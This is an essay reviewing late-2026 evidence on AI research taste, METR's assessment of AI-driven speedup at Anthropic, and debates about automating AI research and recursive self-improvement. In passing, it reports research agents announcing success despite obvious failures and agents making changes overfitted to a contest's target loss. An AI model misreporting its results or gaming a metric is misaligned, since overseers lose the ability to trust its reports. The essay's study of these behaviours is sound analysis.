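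In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) judged models' choices against the plans of a paper's own authors instead of a panel's preferences. They showed eight models the goal and results of a recent machine-learning paper and asked which of two directions the project should take next. The paper's authors had recommended one, and the other came from a similar paper. The test used 80 pairs from 19 papers, and each model saw every pair in both orders.

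The models saw each pair twice. They chose the authors' direction both times on 45% to 67.5% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and the other direction both times on 15% to 36%. In a small pilot, ten people who saw each pair once chose the authors' direction 61% of the time.

A program that always chose the direction more similar to the project's description would have scored 80%, better than any model, so a high score needn't reflect taste. Trehan and Chopra do not treat the original authors' choices as objectively correct. On 24 of the pairs, at least four models consistently preferred the alternative. When models disagreed with the original authors, they often favoured larger scale or wider application. The models may share a bias, or some of the alternatives may be better, but to find out, someone would have to carry out both projects.

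### Seeing how the research turned out

Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* describes a test based on 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher working with Claude took a detour that delayed the investigation. Anthropic showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

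Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher could have done better, so these numbers do not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than the company's researchers. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's choice was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview also won at that rate, it would win most comparisons overall only if more than two-thirds of the researchers' decisions were detours. The judge also had results only for the researcher's choice, because nobody followed the model's suggestions. Some of those suggestions might have led to worse detours.

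*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) dealt with this problem by having agents try to run every option. Six models each read seven new papers on language processing, working on each paper once alone and once as a team of copies. Each time, the model proposed five small experiments, predicted whether each would pass a threshold it had set, and ranked them by how worthwhile they were. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three auditing models judged the results.

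The auditors and a separate check of the literature found 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would think of. On one paper, the four larger models all wrote the same experiment first, both alone and in teams, which was to check an argument in the paper's appendix.

In 38% of cases, the models' top choice was the experiment the auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. Choosing the experiment the model had written first worked about as well (a difference of 3 percentage points, 95% interval −8 to 15). Models often ranked the experiments in roughly the order they had written them, so they may use most of their judgment in coming up with ideas and add little by ranking them.

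The forecasts gave a similar result. Kanke measured them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the experiment passed, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The models scored 0.192, while always forecasting the average pass rate would have scored 0.240. A fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and short descriptions of the experiments did about as well, so the original model's extra reading while designing the experiments didn't measurably improve its forecasts.

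No people took part in the study, so it can't show whether researchers would have chosen better. Models also supplied all the labels, and two of the three auditors were among the models being tested.

### How each standard can mislead

The same idea would score very differently under the three standards. The table shows roughly how four kinds of idea would probably score under each.

| Kind of idea | Expert preference | Later publication or citation | Result of running it |
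|---|---|---|---|
| Good idea that nobody else has | Uncertain | Low | High |
| Fashionable idea that doesn't work | High | High at first | Low |
| Obvious experiment with a predictable result | Low or moderate | High | High |
| Good idea spoiled by a bug | High | Low | Low |

Experts can be wrong about what will work. In an earlier study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, researchers rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than those of human experts. Kanke reports that this advantage disappeared once researchers carried out the ideas. A panel may also share the assumptions of its field or workplace. The ten judges for TASTE came from two AI safety organisations, so when a model disagrees with them, either the model or the judges may be mistaken.

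Judging proposals by whether similar work is later published has the opposite weakness to a novelty rating, because it penalises good ideas that nobody else had and rewards obvious ones. If ten groups are likely to try the next step after a new paper, a model's proposal to take that step will almost certainly match a later publication, even though the field did not need the suggestion. For automating research, the most useful proposals may be those that people would not have pursued anyway, and these get no credit under this standard.

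Even after an experiment has been run, whether it worked depends on what the researcher counts as success. In rTaste, four attempts at one paper tested whether a model's own errors did more harm than random errors of the same size. The reviewing models judged that all four results supported the idea. Three of the experiments required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed.

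Judging research taste by pass rate can also favor cautious researchers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two-thirds of the less obvious experiments in rTaste and usually set stricter tests. Their sound experiments passed 25% of the time, compared with 52% for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. But half of the sound experiments that failed still gave informative evidence.

Cost is also a problem. Each experiment in rTaste could use one chip for at most 45 minutes, and laboratories can rarely afford to run rejected options at a larger scale. For their most important choices, they therefore have to rely on expert opinion or wait for other researchers' work. Kanke also needed auditors to rate the experiments' value, because the results alone weren't enough to judge it.

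### Whether models' judgment is improving

Only Anthropic's comparison shows clear improvement over time. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the 129 comparisons, and five months later Mythos Preview won 64%, or about 17 more. The difference is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but it gives only a rough idea of the rate of improvement. Anthropic made all the models and also supplied the judge.

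TASTE scores show no clear trend among models released between October 2025 and August 2026. Opus 5 scored close to chance, though it had done about as well as the best experts at designing experiments in TasteVal. This suggests that a model can be good at improving a score without being able to predict which proposals experts will prefer. But TASTE has only 92 pairs, too few to rule out steady progress. Reliably distinguishing a model that gets 60% right from one that gets 65% would take roughly 1,500 pairs if each model judged a separate set.

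In IdeaTaste, newer models did worse at matching ideas. The two models trained before 2026 reached about 26% of the human level, while the four released in 2026 reached 14%, even though the newer ones might have seen some of the papers in training. All six were lightweight or open models, so the comparison doesn't show whether the strongest models are improving. The lower matching scores also don't mean that the proposals got worse. Reviewers gave the proposals from all four newer models higher overall ratings than those from Llama 4 Scout, one of the two older models, and three of the four also beat the other, Claude Haiku 4.5.

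Zhong and colleagues are continuing IdeaTaste as a public leaderboard that will compare new proposals with papers people have yet to write. Models can't have seen those papers in training, and repeated rounds could eventually show a trend in scores. But a rising score would show that models are getting better at predicting what research people will do, which may not be the research most worth doing.

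## What happens when AI systems do AI research

When a company uses AI throughout its research, its progress depends on the models' coding, taste and learning, and on the judgment of its staff. In the most detailed outside look at such a company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. It is much harder to say how much of this speedup comes from better taste or learning rather than faster coding.

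### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, algorithmic efficiency and the use of AI agents. Anthropic declined a few of their requests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and METR received no payment except free tokens.

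METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale of general capability. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends on which models it includes. Anthropic's figure, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic has not released. Three of these finished training between July and October. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies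 do. Overall, METR judges that progress has roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If progress has exactly doubled, that estimate implies that Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. The 80% figure is very uncertain, and METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

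The index also relies on tasks that are easy to check, which reinforcement learning teaches best. A model could improve a lot on such tasks without getting any better at choosing problems or learning from months of work. METR gives this as one reason it may be overestimating the acceleration. Another is that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. But the index has sometimes risen more slowly than models' real-world effects.

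Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and used it on a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the speedup could help other companies go faster. Readers would need the same information to distinguish the contribution of research taste from that of coding. Even researchers at METR and Anthropic, who had access to it, were unsure how to combine the evidence.

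Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both organisations used Anthropic's data. METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed its early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

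### How much of the speedup comes from models' judgment

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, not by working fully autonomously. McCandlish summarizes METR's findings as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. People therefore still supply much of the research taste behind those contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

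If METR is right, a company can roughly double its rate of progress before its models can direct the most important research. The models may still contribute some research taste before then. An assistant that suggests a better baseline or points out something odd in a graph improves the choice of experiments, even if a researcher makes the final decision.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to judge who had led each piece of work, so the figure depends on how well they can do that. Claude's share of the coding is much higher, at 80% according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Because planning takes so little time, Claude's share of the work could also differ a lot from its share of the important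 decisions. People also still set the priorities at OpenAI, according to the company's September account of its own research.

Employees' estimates of their own productivity are much higher. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR regards these answers, mostly from informal polls on Slack, as very weak evidence. In a May 2026 review, it had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

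But a 12-fold gain for individuals could be consistent with a doubling of the company's pace of research. If that pace grows as labor to the power of 0.2, the typical exponent in METR's timelines model, 12 times the labor makes research 1.6 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.3, the figure is 2.1. Research speeds up less than labor grows because compute hasn't grown along with it.

The amount of code gives another estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic added eight times as much code a day to the company's software as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents alone must therefore have more than doubled each researcher's output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. The effect on research can be much smaller than eightfold. For example, if output is the square root of coding multiplied by the square root of everything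 else, eight times the coding gives 2.8 times the output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and the extra code may well be worth less than handwritten code.

With the same two exponents, 2.8 times the labor would make research overall only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast, which leaves much of the doubling unexplained. Models choosing better experiments could account for some of the gap, but so could faster debugging, better use of idle chips, or an exponent higher than 0.3. These calculations are rough, and most of the evidence that would replace them is in the redacted part of METR's assessment.

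METR also found no sign that a shortage of data, training compute or experiment compute would stop Anthropic's progress over the following 12 months. This is some evidence that models' need for large amounts of data won't soon halt improvement, at least on well-specified tasks. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the project and isn't confident in its conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

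### Shallow and deep ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun

Public contests are easier to examine because contributors publish their code. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors train a 124-million-parameter model on eight H100s. They cut the time to reach the target loss from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026.

In April 2026, METR (2026) classified all 77 records by how obvious the idea was and where it came from. A shallow contribution might lower a setting or upgrade a software library, while a deep one is a new idea or an unexpected use of one from another field. Together, the records made training 31 times faster. Shallow and moderate contributions account for a factor of about 21, which leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for deeper ideas.

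A researcher with little originality could therefore have made a lot of progress in this contest, but only because others had already done the original research. Contributors made training 6.7 times faster with techniques they borrowed directly, and another three times faster with techniques they adapted. There now seem to be fewer ideas left to borrow. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, compared with a third of those from January 2025 onwards.

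Four of the records credit an AI agent as well as a person, and none of the four is deep. One agent, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR doesn't conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people, because recent human records look much the same. If one recent record in five were deep, four records picked at random would include no deep ones 41% of the time. METR also doesn't know how much the human partners directed the agents, or how many attempts failed.

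### How far an agent's budget goes

To get better evidence, METR (2026) ran its own agents on the speedrun and reported the results in July. It proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is a better choice than the person only below that budget.

METR first estimated what human progress costs. Two leading contributors said they had spent about 142 hours on six records that improved the time by a total of 9.8%, or around 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a model estimate the hours behind every record from its code, and raised these estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. It settled on 16 hours for each 1%, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. At that rate, an agent that spends $5,000 has to find a 2% improvement to do as well as a person.

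Six models then started from a record set in March 2026. Each could use 32 H100s and spend up to about $10,000 on chips and tokens over five days. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero, because their apparent gains were noise that vanished when METR reran their code. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The table shows how the results for the two best models change if human progress is cheaper or more expensive than METR thinks.

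| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The horizon is so sensitive because the agents' progress slows down. Opus 4.8 improved the time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, while METR's main estimate is that $10,000 of human labor would improve it by roughly 4%. METR explains the pattern by comparing research to picking apples. A person picks more slowly but can reach higher, whereas an agent that can reach only the low branches soon runs out of apples, so sending it back doesn't double the harvest.

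The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because METR counted only labor costs for people but included the cost of chips for the agents, and experiments made up 70–90% of most agents' costs. METR thinks a more economical setup would lower the cost of the gains but not make them much larger. The contributors used far less hardware. One spent about $3,000 of his own money on 18 records, and one of the two told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". The agents had plenty of compute, so choosing experiments more carefully would probably have helped them more than extra chips.

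The agents mostly made small adjustments. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, largely by trying different combinations of the same few settings. The speedrun's maintainer described their work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and said it would be less useful for training other models. He would have accepted roughly 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for only 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected changes that were too closely tailored to the contest's target loss, such as freezing part of the network once the loss was within 0.001 of it.

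There were exceptions. GPT-5.5 noticed from its logs how long each training step took and rewrote the program's data loading, which produced a gain of about 0.4%. The maintainer called this the "coolest one" of the batch. Opus 4.8 got most of its lasting gain by shortening the training schedule and giving a larger share of it to the final stage, when the model trains on longer stretches of text.

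The human contributors, by contrast, spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One spent about 20 hours studying the model's errors and internal behaviour before he had a hypothesis worth testing, which led to a 0.7% improvement. He rarely reads papers and deliberately looks for strange ideas that they don't contain. The agents pursued easy gains early and seldom tried anything so ambitious. Jaffe and Sherburn likewise found no inventions by models or experts in TasteVal.

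A model can also seem insightful when it is recalling something from its training data. When METR started agents from a 2024 record, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements and proposed one that people had added after that record. METR left those runs out of its main results and started the main runs from a record recent enough that no model showed any knowledge of later improvements.

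Newer models have since done much better on a related contest. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 autonomous runs by 18 models that aimed to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. The starting program needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The table shows the share of that gap that each of four models closed.

| Model | After 24 hours | Best result | Agent time |
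|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 made as much progress after the first day as during it, so it didn't just use up the easy gains and stop. The result is weaker evidence of original research than it looks, because catching up with a record is easier than beating it. People had already found a way to reach 2,600 steps, and a model may have seen some of their methods in training. METR's agents, by contrast, had to improve on the latest record they knew about. By November, METR was finding it harder to measure how good models are at such work, according to the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

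### Attempts at whole research projects

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, February 2026) leaves more for the agent to work out than a speedrun, which supplies the goal and a very precise score. It takes five well-regarded machine-learning papers, keeps their data, tests and baselines, and removes the method that each paper proposed, so the agent has to come up with its own. An agent running GPT-5 beat the baselines in only 1 of 15 attempts and completed about a quarter of the smaller tasks within the projects. But in a single run it outperformed the original researchers' method. Agents running Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable.

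The agents' failures came more from poor judgment than from poor coding. They were impatient, trusted weak hypotheses too much, managed their time and computing power badly, and struggled to coordinate parallel experiments.

Trehan and Chopra had described similar problems a month earlier in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. They tried four times to have a chain of six AI agents produce a machine-learning paper, from the idea to the finished text. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted by a conference for AI-written research. The agents tended to announce success despite obvious failures, and to drift towards a simpler method when the planned one proved difficult. They also lost track of earlier decisions during long projects and designed weak experiments. Four attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the descriptions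 show where in a project the agents' judgment failed.

Both studies tested models that are now well out of date, and later work suggests that some of the weaknesses have faded. Impatience seems to have declined the most. In July, METR still had to prompt its agents to keep going because they often stopped without trying very hard, but Fable 5 kept finding improvements for more than a week in Prime Intellect's runs. Overconfidence has been more persistent. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 mistook noise for progress throughout METR's test. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made real gains, but their running scores still overstated those gains. Even Fable 5.1 rarely checked for chance variation in TasteVal.

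## Whether AI research can be automated without these faculties

Models that rarely produce new ideas and seldom check whether their results are due to chance are already speeding up AI research. Companies might therefore be able to automate all of it before models learn as efficiently as people or have a good researcher's taste. Dwarkesh Patel doubted this for a long time, then changed his mind in the autumn of 2026.

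### Patel's change of mind

In his June essay on the data gap, Patel asked whether models need human-level sample efficiency to do office work or AI research. He thought they don't need it for common office tasks, because developers can spread the cost of inefficient training over billions of sessions. He was more doubtful about jobs that regularly involve problems far from the training data, and he counted software engineering among them.

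The same essay gave a reason to think that better training methods alone would achieve little. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, were then only about four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can collect training data from the answers a rival's model gives them, but they can't learn its training methods that way. Patel concluded that data was the main driver of progress, and much of that data came from human experts. In August, introducing the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, he said he had long expected expert data to be a bottleneck, but that Greenblatt had made a good case for a large speedup.

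By November, Patel expected AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). He cited signs that research was already speeding up, including METR's assessment of Anthropic. At OpenAI, the top 10% of researchers by coding agent use went from about $1,000 of use a day in early summer to over $7,000 by the end of August, though these figures don't measure how much they discovered. Patel gave more weight to AI's progress in mathematics.

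According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, Patel used to believe that AI learns a skill only if developers have many clear, checkable examples of it. He still largely believes this. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) writes that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't be his video editor. However, he now counts AI research among the things that developers can check and have models practise.

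### The analogy with mathematics

In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in October 2026 one solved the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours. Patel attributes such results to persistence and a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. Together, these can partly substitute for taste. A mathematician has to judge which approach to spend the next month on, while a model can try hundreds, including some from fields the mathematician has never studied.

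Greenblatt explained to Patel how developers could train the same abilities for AI research. They could give a model eight H100s and ask it to train a small language model, an image classifier or a game-playing program as well as possible. A computer scores each attempt, and reinforcement learning rewards the best ones. He thinks machine learning suits this kind of training even better than mathematics does. Someone trying to halve a training time can see when they are partway there, whereas a mathematician often can't tell how close a proof is. Improvements also tend to combine, so three changes that each make training 1.2 times as fast would together make it about 1.7 times as fast.

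Patel adds that mathematics and AI research have different goals. Mathematicians want to understand mathematics and often value a theorem mainly for the new theory that comes out of proving it. AI companies want better models, whether or not anyone can explain why a change works. Working through a long list of narrow questions would therefore be worth much more in AI research than in mathematics.

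The number of automated researchers could also make up for their weaknesses. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes Patel's estimate that each one would do about 50 times as much work a week as a person. Working ten times as fast for 168 hours a week instead of 40 gives a factor of 42, so the estimate is only a little high.

The analogy with mathematics is weakest on checking, because a proof that passes a reliable checker stays correct, while a training method that works better on a small model may lose its advantage on a large one. Greenblatt expects "pretty good, but not amazing" transfer of skills from small research tasks to the research that matters.

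### How someone could have invented the transformer earlier

Patel's example from AI research is the transformer, which appeared in 2017. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, has a half-finished essay on how someone could have invented it two years earlier. *You Could've Invented Transformers* similarly proposes a tutorial that would start with the most primitive language models and build up to the full design in logical steps.

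Before the transformer, most neural language models were recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. To connect a pronoun with a name 50 words earlier, such a network has to preserve the name through 50 updates to that summary. Training is also slow, because a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once has to finish each word before it starts the next. Attention lets each word draw directly on any other, however far away, and lets the network process a whole training text at once. Patel points out that many researchers had already identified attention as a way to get these benefits. Translation systems had included it since about 2014 as an addition to a recurrent network, and the transformer kept attention but removed the recurrence.

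A persistent researcher without much taste could have taken that step, because engineers routinely remove parts of a system one at a time to see how the score changes, and translation already had a standard score. The researcher would not have needed to foresee that the result could also be used to write programs and generate images.

Two years may be slightly too generous, however, because two standard parts of the transformer date from after mid-2015: residual connections, which let information bypass a layer, and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range. Researchers already had methods similar to both, so someone might have invented the transformer earlier using those.

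Hindsight is a bigger problem, because we already know which parts to combine. Suppose a researcher in 2015 knew 30 promising techniques and suspected that some set of five would work well together. There are 142,506 such sets. At $100 a run, the price of the chip time for one TasteVal attempt, testing each set once would cost about $14 million. A large company could afford that today, but not if every set needed careful tuning or a $10 million run. Wide knowledge would rule out many of the sets before testing, but that is already a form of taste.

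Greenblatt's own example shows how much can go wrong between having an idea and making it work. He thinks researchers could have used reinforcement learning to teach GPT-3 to reason step by step, with interesting results in mathematics. Patel asked why the many people trying to crack reasoning in 2022 hadn't done so. Greenblatt blamed bugs, poorly chosen settings and too little compute to make up for such mistakes. He thinks models lack taste in these small experimental decisions more than they lack deep insight. He therefore disagrees with the strongest version of the argument, that taste doesn't matter at all. He is optimistic because he sees this kind of taste improving, and TasteVal provides some support for his view.

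### Good questions and slow answers

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, describes automation as moving up through levels of mathematics. Machines took over calculation first and may now take over proof, but choosing questions and inventing new fields are higher still, and Ord sees very little evidence that AI can do either. Patel answers that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem anyway. Both can be right about mathematics, but they differ on how much the higher levels matter in other fields. Ord's essay is about mathematics, so it doesn't show that AI research depends on them. But Ord also told Wiblin in July that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

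An automatic score would miss how important some results are, as an example from the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* shows. In the 1820s, Niels Abel proved that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. A few years later, Évariste Galois took a different approach to the same question, which led to group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. A proof checker would give both results full marks once they were complete, though only Galois's opened up a new field. Group theory later became important in physics and cryptography, and Patel, the podcast's host, suggested that confirming its value took about a hundred years. People were slow to recognise that value too. Sanderson, who makes the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, noted that the academy rejected Galois's papers, which were incomplete and hard to follow.

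Patel has also used the astronomer Johannes Kepler to show what persistence can achieve. In his interview *Terence Tao*, Patel compared Kepler to a language model set to produce unusually random output. Kepler spent about 20 years testing possible relationships between the planets' orbits, some based on musical harmony, against Tycho Brahe's observations, and one turned out to be a law of planetary motion.

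The mathematician Terence Tao replied that the observations deserve as much credit as the ideas. Brahe's were ten times as precise as earlier ones, and without that precision Kepler would have failed. Kepler was also lucky that his third law held, since he had fitted it to only six planets. Johann Bode later fitted a rule to the planets' distances from the Sun, and the discoveries of Uranus and Ceres seemed to confirm it. Then astronomers found Neptune, far from where the rule predicted. Someone who tries enough rules on six data points will find one that fits by accident, and an automated researcher with only a handful of frontier training runs to learn from faces the same risk.

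Tao's more difficult point is that a better theory can make worse predictions at first. Copernicus's Sun-centred system was less accurate than the Earth-centred one, which astronomers had been adjusting for over a thousand years. A researcher who kept whichever theory predicted best would have rejected it. In his introduction to the interview, Patel wrote that such theories survive through judgment and rules of thumb that we can't put into words, let alone use to train a model. Tao thinks an idea's value also depends on what people later do with it, so developers may never be able to teach models to recognise important ideas the way they teach them to solve narrower problems.

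He applied this to the transformer too. Another design might have been the first to handle language well and then become the standard. That helps Patel's case, since a working invention is easier to find if several would have worked.

Greenblatt answers all these examples by saying that machine learning is a shallow subject. Patel had suggested scaling laws as an idea that a score-driven researcher might miss, because the researcher would have to think of comparing many models of different sizes. Greenblatt replied that anyone can explain scaling laws in a few minutes, unlike the deepest ideas in mathematics. But an idea that is easy to explain may still be hard to think of, as Darwin's theory of natural selection was. Thomas Huxley called himself stupid for not having thought of it. Patel also wondered whether machine learning only looks shallow because it is young, in which case its easy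 discoveries could run out by 2030.

### Who chooses what to measure

On X, Cindy Wu objected to Patel's November essay, arguing that someone has to define a score before anyone can improve it. She thinks most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that models can't cheat. Patel replied that good measures already exist. The table lists the ones he suggested, with a weakness of each.

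| Measure | What it could miss |
|---|---|
| Loss on unseen text | The quality of an argument, which barely affects the loss |
| Speed at mastering an unfamiliar video game | Learning that takes months or has no clear goal |
| Working out general relativity from texts written before 1700 | Discoveries whose answer the examiner doesn't already know |
| Number of open mathematical problems solved | Choosing which problems to pose |

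The third test may also be impossible, because Einstein relied on nineteenth-century mathematics and observations that no text from before 1700 contains.

Patel's best defence is that a real advance in learning improves performance on many tasks. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and both proved useful for much else. A trick that exploits one test usually helps only on that test, so a company that tracks dozens of measures can tell the difference. Wu still has a point, because a measure becomes less useful once systems score near its maximum. GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 within a year of the benchmark's release, yet Patel still employs human video editors. Someone now has to devise a harder test that captures what the games left out.

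The argument for full automation therefore depends on whether models that solve well-specified problems also become good at specifying them. Some ability seems to carry over. On TasteVal's tasks without a visible score, the newer of two models was better at choosing what to measure, though only within problems someone else had set.

There is much less evidence of progress in choosing problems. In TASTE, Opus 5 scored close to chance at judging proposals. In IdeaTaste, a lightweight model without assigned topics explored a much narrower range of research than people did. These tests are small or use imperfect standards, so they don't prove that the ability is missing. Greenblatt sees a continuum from the minor theories and new constructions that models already produce in mathematics to discoveries like group theory, with models gradually moving along it. If he is right, the two skills should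 improve together, with problem selection some way behind.

People could also keep choosing the problems. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* accepts that taste is hard to train. But models can write code, look for bugs and watch experiments without taste, and a researcher who gets results sooner can act on more ideas. Suppose choosing problems takes 5% of researchers' working time and models do everything else 50 times as fast. The work as a whole then goes about 14 times as fast (1/(0.05 + 0.95/50)). The 5% is made up, and a shortage of compute would reduce the gain in progress.

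That calculation assumes that choosing doesn't get harder when there are more options. Tao thinks AI has made generating ideas almost effortless, which leaves people with thousands of theories to check and no way to judge that many. Someone directing 50 times as many experiments will also have to read the results of all of them.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, sees a similar limit. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers what technical obstacle would most likely be the reason if there were no superintelligence by 2036. Schulman described a cycle in which each new model amazes people, then starts to seem dumb after a month or so. He said research gets stuck wherever the model has poor judgment or can't check its own work, so writing far more code doesn't make anyone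 100 times as productive. This cycle, he said, might repeat more often than people expect. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman engineers within a few years without becoming very different in nature. He thinks good ideas will then matter more compared with good execution.

### Whether better AI research would improve everything else

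In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) mostly accepts that AI research can be automated but disputes that this would produce AI that is better than people at every job. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Reed thinks an AI system improving itself inside a data centre would keep getting better at its tests without becoming much more capable outside it.

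Reed's argument starts from the claim that models become good at what they practise. Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for models, describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to correct one failure. Most jobs offer little to practise on. The internet holds an enormous amount of finished code, but for negotiating or running for office it holds only descriptions and advice. Reed gives the example of the card game Dominion. Claude can write persuasive strategy advice for the game but doesn't play it very well, because it learned from advice rather than from records of good play.

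Reed argues that better sample efficiency wouldn't help if the relevant data doesn't exist. Like Patel, he doubts that anyone can accurately simulate a task they don't yet understand. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a common coding test. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. For example, a data centre's files can't show what customers will pay for a new product, because the customers haven't decided yet. Reed therefore expects progress in most fields to depend on using models in the economy. When he published the essay in May, he could cite Patel as an ally.

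Patel now expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times as many practice environments as exist today. If each automated engineer works 50 times as fast as a person, a 10,000-fold increase would take 200 of them for every engineer who builds environments now, which is plausible for a large company. This would address how slowly environments are built, but it wouldn't help with tasks for which nobody has the information needed to build one.

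A study by Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, has a similar gap. They compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. This is good evidence that automated researchers could improve pretraining data. But the study doesn't cover the expert examples that developers add after pretraining, which were central to Patel's argument in June.

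Reed and Patel are partly talking about different kinds of generality. As Reed says, a skill that a model learns in one environment may be of little use in another, but a learning method that researchers develop on one problem may still work on many others, as the transformer did. Automated research could therefore produce widely useful methods but models that still need separate practice for each job. Reed's objection would be much weaker if one of those methods let models learn a job while doing it.

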